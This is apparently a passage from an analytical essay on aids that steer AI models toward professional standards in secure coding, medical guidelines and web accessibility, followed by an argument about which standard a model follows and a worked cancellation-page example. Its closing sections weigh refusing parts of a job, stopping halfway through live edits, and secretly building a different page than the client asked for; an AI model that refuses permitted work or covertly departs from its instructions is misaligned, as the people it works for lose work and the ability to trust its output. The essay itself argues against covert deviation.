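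All 14 models fully incorporated far fewer of the changes than they recognised. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0%, was clinically correct on 91.6% and fully incorporated 77.9%. The figures for the much smaller Qwen3-4B were 90.8%, 80.2% and 58.5%.

The models rarely repeated the old advice. Outdated content remained in 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers, while 41.5% were incomplete. Common mistakes included leaving out a condition and misstating the strength of a recommendation. When the researchers told the model to put the new evidence first, outdated content fell to 4.3% and clinical correctness rose to 82.6%. The share of answers that fully incorporated the new evidence hardly changed, at 59.3%.

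The prompt asked for a concise recommendation, which may have caused some of these omissions. The models were also less likely to incorporate a revision fully when the new recommendation was long. A doctor might get a better answer by asking for a complete one.

Incomplete answers aren't always dangerous. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers and judged 144 incomplete. Of those, 61 were clinically incorrect and 83 were still correct. The clinicians were slightly stricter than GPT-5, judging 52.0% of the answers complete compared with GPT-5's 57.3%.

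The study doesn't show how much the document helped, because GPT-5 judged only answers written with the new evidence. The test was also easier than ordinary use in one respect, because the researchers had already found the right guideline and picked out the relevant evidence, which a model would otherwise have to do itself.

For code, Shi and Zhang (2025) built a reference collection designed for models in *RESCUE*. They cite an earlier study in which adding descriptions of weakness classes to the prompt didn't significantly improve security, and they argue that such descriptions are too abstract. Their collection starts from 704 known flaws and the code that fixed them. GPT-4o condensed these into practical guidelines for each class, such as replacing `yaml.load()` with `yaml.safe_load()`. A separate program cut the fixed code down to the lines that mattered for security.

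For each new task, the model first drafts a program and describes what could go wrong. The system searches the collection using that description and the functions in the draft, then gives the model the best-matching guideline and example to use when rewriting the program.

Across six models, this method produced working and secure code 4.8 percentage points more often than the next-best method, and the models kept 98.7% of their ability to write working code. The gain over using no security aid should be larger, since the comparison is with other aids. But all six models are old, and the security results come from 94 tasks that Shi and Zhang checked with CodeQL, which can fail to flag insecure programs.

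### Checks that an agent can run

A skill file is an instruction document, sometimes with scripts, that a coding agent can load for a particular type of task. Huq and colleagues searched GitHub for skill files on web accessibility and tested two widely copied ones. One describes a general accessibility audit, and the other covers only colour contrast and includes three scripts that check it. The researchers edited both so that agents would use them after building the site, without the user having to ask.

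They then rebuilt 24 of their 90 websites with each file, using the same agents and models as before:

| | No skill file | General file | Contrast file with scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accessibility score | 88.06 | 92.13 | 92.56 |
| Elements with too little contrast | 12.5% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Functional tests passed | 97.4% | 78.4% | 94.3% |
| Sites where the agent ran an accessibility check | 0 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
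| Extra tokens | – | 53% | 41% |

Both files improved accessibility, but no site was free of violations. With the general file, five of the 24 sites scored worse than before. The course catalogues didn't improve on average, while the meal planners gained seven points.

The general file also broke many features. The meal planners passed 93% of their functional tests without it and only 62.5% with it. Repeated runs of the same set-up differed by about seven points on average, so chance could explain the three-point loss with the contrast file but probably not the 19-point loss with the general one. This is probably because changing a colour rarely affects how a page works, whereas a general audit leads the agent to rewrite menus and forms it has already finished.

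Having a script made agents much more likely to check their work. Of the 166 accessibility checks that agents ran with the contrast file, 157 used the scripts supplied with it. More than half of the agents with the general file read about accessibility but never tested for it.

Some repairs created new barriers. Agents gave buttons more descriptive hidden labels that no longer matched the visible text, which can cause trouble for people who control a page by speaking the words they see. In a very small test, three blind testers compared three of the sites and reported 38 problems without the general file and 32 with it.

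Huq and colleagues recommend testing both accessibility and ordinary functions after each round of repairs. This seems sensible given the results, but they didn't try it.

### Warnings while the model writes

A static analyser can check a program before it is finished. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* ran the analyser Semgrep after every line of code. Whenever Semgrep raised a warning, the system deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the warning and a suggested fix to the prompt, and let the model continue.

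The results were best on 73 Python tasks chosen for the test set because analysers often flag their solutions. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote working and secure programs for 52.5% of them without help and 64.4% with the warnings. Using the warnings took 1.7 times as many tokens. The share of programs that worked fell from 96.3% to 82.2%, so making the programs more secure broke some of them.

The model did almost as well without an analyser. When it criticised and revised its own finished programs, it reached 63.5%, although it used 18 times as many tokens as it did without help. This partly tests the review that Sun and colleagues recommended for coding agents. But self-criticism lowered the rate of an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, from 34.7% to 25.6%. The analyser's warnings didn't significantly help that model either.

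Semgrep and Bandit were poor at distinguishing secure programs from insecure ones. On these tasks, 45.5% of DeepSeek's working programs were insecure, compared with 47.6% of the working programs that at least one analyser flagged. The warnings may have helped partly by serving as a general reminder about security, but the study didn't include a plain reminder for comparison.

Models can break a program by following a wrong warning. The web applications in BaxBench have to accept connections from outside their own machine, and Semgrep warns against the setting that allows this. The prompt told the models to ignore advice that conflicted with the task, but they removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, which made the applications unreachable. For DeepSeek, the share of applications that both worked and were secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

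Attacks succeeded against fewer of these applications, but mainly because the attacks couldn't reach them. Someone who counted only successful attacks would have thought the warnings worked. The paper suggests removing warnings that conflict with the task before the model receives them.

Measuring the benefit by the analyser's own findings also exaggerated it. On the 73 Python tasks, the share of DeepSeek's programs that worked and had no warnings rose from 10.0% to 57.1%, while the share that worked and were secure rose by only 12 percentage points. The second measure is also imperfect because it relies on a language model's judgement. Two human experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed with each other on only 33.

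### The aids side by side

The studies use different tasks and measures, so the sizes of the gains don't rank the aids against each other.

| Aid | Field and study | Gain | Cost | Remaining failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence reminder | Code, Wu and colleagues | 16 to 22 points more working and secure code for three models, 1 point for a fourth | Working code changed by −3.2 to +2.5 points | More than half of tasks, especially where safety depends on an unstated policy |
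| Security instructions | Code, Blain and Noiseux | 4 points fewer flagged programs | Working code not measured | Memory allocation |
| Weakness chosen by the agent or named | Code, Zhao and colleagues | About 3 points more working and secure code | 7 or 1.6 points less working code | Over 70% of working code still insecure |
| List of human values | Shop components, Chen and colleagues | 15 points fewer deceptive components, not significant | Not measured | No change for DeepSeek-V3 |
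| Requirements from a manual | Code, Farinha | 6 more of 59 programs and 1 more of 28 applications, not significant | 5 fewer working in each set | Weaknesses that the manual omits |
| Evidence from the new guideline | Medicine, Zeng and colleagues | No comparison without it | Not measured | 22% of revisions incomplete for the best model |
| Retrieved guidelines and examples | Code, Shi and Zhang | 4.8 points over the next-best method | About 1% of the ability to write working code | Flaws that CodeQL misses |
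| General accessibility file | Websites, Huq and colleagues | 4.1 points on the accessibility score | 19 points of function, 53% more tokens | Violations on every site, some of them new |
| Contrast file with scripts | Websites, Huq and colleagues | 4.5 points on the accessibility score | 3 points of function, 41% more tokens | Violations on every site |
| Analyser warnings during writing | Code, *Static Analysis Guidance* | 12 points on favourable tasks, a loss of 10 on web applications | 14 to 18 points less working code | Flaws the analyser misses, programs broken by wrong warnings |

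## Which standard a model should follow when practice and standards differ

Reminders, reference documents and automatic checks can move a model towards a standard, but someone first has to decide which standard the model should follow when a request doesn't specify one. One argument for the professional standard is that users often can't judge the work, bad work often harms other people, and one model repeats its default across a huge number of jobs.

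### Testing the premises

Users often can't judge the work when the fault is invisible, as with a weak password hash. But a security engineer can check the code, and most readers can tell when a product review is padded. A business that asks for a cancellation page with a hidden button can also judge the result, because it knows what the page does and wants it to do that. So the premise that users can't judge the work fails where practice is bad because it is profitable.

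Harm to other people also varies by field. A website's owner chooses how to store passwords, but a breach exposes its visitors' passwords. Outdated advice about a dose mostly harms the patient who asked, and an insecure script that runs only on its author's laptop may harm nobody. People can accept a risk for themselves but not for others, so a model has much more reason to provide a weak method when a programmer knowingly chooses it for a private script than when a shop owner chooses it for a system that customers use.

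The third premise, about scale, is the most clearly true. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, suggests imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message, because Claude's answers are "more like policies than individual choices". Suppose most of 1,000 people asking for a login page are only experimenting. A slow password hash is still the better policy, because it hardly affects them and protects the other users' customers.

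Scale also multiplies mistakes. If 1,000 programmers each have a 5% chance of misunderstanding a standard, about 50 of them will get it wrong. If they all rely on one model that has a 5% chance of misunderstanding it, the expected number is still 50, but they will all be right or all be wrong. Anthropic lists duplicated errors among its reasons for Claude to be cautious about acting independently. Scale makes choosing the right default more important without showing which default is right.

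### Reasons to follow common practice

Consistency with existing work is valuable. Suppose a site stores 50,000 passwords as MD5 hashes and its owner asks an agent to rewrite the login function. If the agent only switches the function to bcrypt, none of the existing customers can log in, because the new function can't match the old hashes. The agent can avoid this by checking each customer's password against the old hash at their next login, then replacing it with a bcrypt hash. Consistency is a reason to plan the change carefully, but only a weak reason to keep MD5. If the owner asked only for a small repair elsewhere on the page, the agent should mention the hashes and leave them unchanged.

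Custom can also reflect knowledge that a written rule lacks. For example, a Semgrep warning led models to make BaxBench's web applications unreachable. Programmers who routinely ignore that warning know how people deploy such software. A model should therefore look for the reason behind a custom before overriding it. There is a good reason to ignore this warning, but MD5 has no comparable advantage for storing new passwords. Judge Hand took a similar view of custom in the tugboat case.

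Sometimes there is no single standard to follow. For a 60-year-old with newly diagnosed high blood pressure and no other illness, Britain's national guideline has long recommended starting with a calcium-channel blocker. The main US guideline accepts that drug and several others, including thiazide-type diuretics. A model can ask where the patient lives, or give both recommendations and name the countries. It shouldn't silently apply the guideline most common in its training data. Doing so may be one reason models matched US antibiotic guidelines better than Norwegian ones. Where a guideline leaves the choice open, local custom is a sensible tiebreaker because doctors are familiar with the drugs they prescribe often.

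Standards can lag behind the evidence. For years, official advice was to require regular password changes. People responded with predictable changes, such as a new digit at the end, and NIST's current guidelines forbid organisations from requiring routine changes. Commercial interests can also influence a standard. In 2019, the World Health Organization withdrew two guidelines on opioid painkillers after two members of the US Congress argued in a report that the manufacturer Purdue had influenced the guidelines. These are good reasons to question a particular standard, but they don't make common practice more reliable. Many organisations followed the old password rule, so a model that copied them would have made the same mistake.

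The user may only want a quick prototype. Someone trying out the layout of a login page with invented accounts doesn't need email confirmation or a lockout after repeated wrong guesses, but a slow password hash takes only one line of code. The model should therefore consider how much work each precaution takes when deciding whether to include it by default. It can list the precautions it left out, preferably in the project's files, where people will still find the list if the prototype goes live.

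Finally, the model may be wrong about the standard. Let q be the probability that it is right, H the harm it prevents if it is right, W the harm it causes if it is wrong, and C the extra cost either way. Following what it takes to be the standard is better than following custom if

q × H > (1 − q) × W + C

For password hashing, q is close to 1 and C is close to 0, so the model should clearly follow the standard. The decision is harder for a drug dose. If a wrong change does four times as much harm as a right one prevents, the model has to be right more than 80% of the time to justify making changes, even if C is 0. GPT-5's accuracy was lower than that on the questions about changed guidelines.

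But following common practice is a poor way to handle this uncertainty. Most of GPT-5's wrong choices were outdated recommendations, and relying on common practice might lead a model to make that mistake more often. Looking up the current guideline raises q, and telling the user which guideline the answer relies on lowers W, because a doctor or pharmacist might then catch the error.

### What developers ask of their models

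Several passages in Anthropic's constitution support following the professional standard. The company compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but "won't violate safety codes that protect others". It generally holds Claude to a higher standard for things nobody asked for than for things someone explicitly requested. It also wants Claude's default behaviours to be "the best behaviors in the relevant context", though operators (the businesses that build products on Claude) and users can adjust them within limits.

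If most programmers write insecure login pages, these passages imply that Claude shouldn't do the same by default. Nobody asked for the security hole, so Claude is more responsible for it than for one a client requested. The comparison with a contractor works well when a trade builds badly but has a sound safety code, and gives less guidance when the code itself is poor. Anthropic also wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence, even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies, which leaves room to depart from a bad guideline.

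Other passages in the constitution favour the client's wishes. It says Claude should respect an operator's right to make reasonable product decisions without justifying them. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. Claude's answers should also meet the user's implicit standards, such as staying in the same programming language. This is harder to apply to a project that uses MD5 throughout, because the existing code suggests one implicit standard and the owner's probable wish for a secure site suggests another.

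Anthropic wants Claude to have "a strong prior toward conventional, expected behavior", but this is not an instruction to follow custom when custom falls short of professional standards. The phrase comes from a passage about an agent that discovers evidence of fraud and considers alerting the authorities. Anthropic warns there against drastic independent action and recommends raising concerns or declining to continue instead. That warning doesn't apply to storing passwords properly when someone asks for a login page, because doing so isn't drastic.

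OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which the company revises often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August 18, 2026 update that clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, describes the section "Do the best work" as setting "basic standards for competence", including factual accuracy, and compares the model to a high-integrity human assistant who gives critical feedback when appropriate.

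OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users and developers can't override, from defaults, which they can. Hard rules mostly forbid things such as contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm, or breaking the law. Defaults are the model's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. OpenAI says it doesn't want models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society. In its example, a model asked for a tobacco company's business plan should write it without first demanding an ethical justification.

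A model that acts on its best guess about what the client wants will follow good practice when the client would want it to. Most owners of a login page would choose a slow hash if they understood the difference, so the model should use one even if the whole profession uses MD5. This approach works less well for deceptive design, because the client may want customers to be confused. If the design is legal, the tobacco example suggests that the model should help, perhaps with some critical feedback.

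OpenAI also lets context change some defaults, such as tone and style, but requires an explicit instruction to change others, such as truthfulness and objectivity. Secure coding could plausibly belong to either group. If it counts as style, a project full of insecure code is enough to change the default, as happened with the agents that copied flaws from neighbouring files. Treating it like truthfulness would require the owner to ask explicitly for the weaker method.

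These documents describe what the companies want, and both companies admit that their models sometimes behave differently. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that OpenAI uses to measure the gap. Anthropic wants Claude to volunteer information that a user would want, yet Claude Opus 5.5 rarely mentioned the flaws in its C and C++ programs, although it could identify most of them when asked. It may not have noticed many of them until it was asked, so this doesn't show that it was hiding them.

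### A cancellation page

Suppose a company that sells an online fitness programme for €15 a month asks a coding agent for a cancellation page that keeps as many subscribers as possible. The company mentions that its competitors make people click through several offers and then phone to cancel. The agent could respond in four ways.

The model could copy the competitors without comment. The company gets roughly what it wanted, but it may not learn that the page is illegal in some places, and subscribers pay for months they don't want. ChatGPT mostly did this when participants in an earlier experiment asked for more sales.

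The model could build the same page and add a note about the legal risk and the likely complaints. This respects the company's right to decide, but it protects subscribers only if someone reads the note and acts on it.

The agent could build the cancellation page to professional standards, with a clear cancel button and perhaps one offer to pause or pay less, which people can skip. It would explain that it left out the extra screens and the phone call, and why. An honest offer still serves the company's aim, since some people will accept it.

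If the model refused the whole job, the company might use another tool or build a worse page itself, and subscribers would gain nothing. Declining only the harmful part and offering to do the rest is usually more useful.

For this request, the third response is the best. The company stated a goal and left the design open, so the agent can pursue the goal by fair means without overriding an instruction. A more specific request, or a different law, can change the answer:

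| What the company asks for | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| Just "a cancellation page" | Do it to standard and say so briefly |
| One discount offer that people can skip | Comply, with nothing to flag |
| Three extra screens, where this is legal and the company refunds unwanted months | Comply and flag |
| The same screens for a yearly plan with no refunds | Decline the extra screens and offer a clear page |
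| Cancellation only by phone, where the law requires an online option | Decline that design and offer an online one |
| A page that confirms the cancellation while the charges continue | Decline |

The legal duty depends on where the subscribers live. Germany has required a cancellation button for most online consumer subscriptions since 2022, and California requires businesses to let people who signed up online cancel online. A US federal law from 2010 requires "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring online charges, which leaves more room for argument about whether a phone call qualifies. The agent often won't know which rules apply, so it can ask, or build a page that satisfies the strictest one, which takes little extra work in this case.

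The total harm depends on how many people are affected as well as how much each loses. If 10,000 people try to cancel in a year and the extra screens make a fifth of them pay for two more months, those 2,000 people lose €30 each, or €60,000 in total. The factors Anthropic wants Claude to weigh include how severe, widespread and reversible a harm is, whether the people affected consented, and how vulnerable they are. Refunds make the loss reversible for subscribers who notice it. A yearly plan without refunds makes the loss larger and permanent, and subscribers haven't agreed to either.

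Which rules apply also depends on whether the model writes the page or talks to the subscribers. Anthropic forbids operators from using Claude to manipulate its users with false urgency or to help break consumer-protection law against them. If Claude runs the company's support chat, a subscriber who wants to cancel is a user, and these rules apply directly. If Claude only writes the page, the same subscriber is a third party, and the more general rules about harm apply. This is somewhat odd, because the page could easily affect more people than the chat does.

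Under OpenAI's approach, the model's response would probably depend more on the law. A page that breaks consumer law conflicts with the hard rules. Three annoying but legal screens look more like the tobacco plan, so the model would build them and might point out the drawbacks.

An agent should also raise its concerns before it edits anything on a live site. If it removes the old cancellation page and then refuses to finish the new one, subscribers may have no way to cancel. Anthropic compares Claude to a surgeon who should decline a doubtful operation beforehand instead of stopping halfway.

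If the three screens are legal and any resulting charges can be refunded, and the company still wants them after hearing the agent's objection, the agent should build them properly. It shouldn't secretly make the cancel button more prominent than the company asked, even though subscribers would benefit. The company would then be relying on a page that differs from the one it thinks it has, and would have good reason to distrust the agent's next work.
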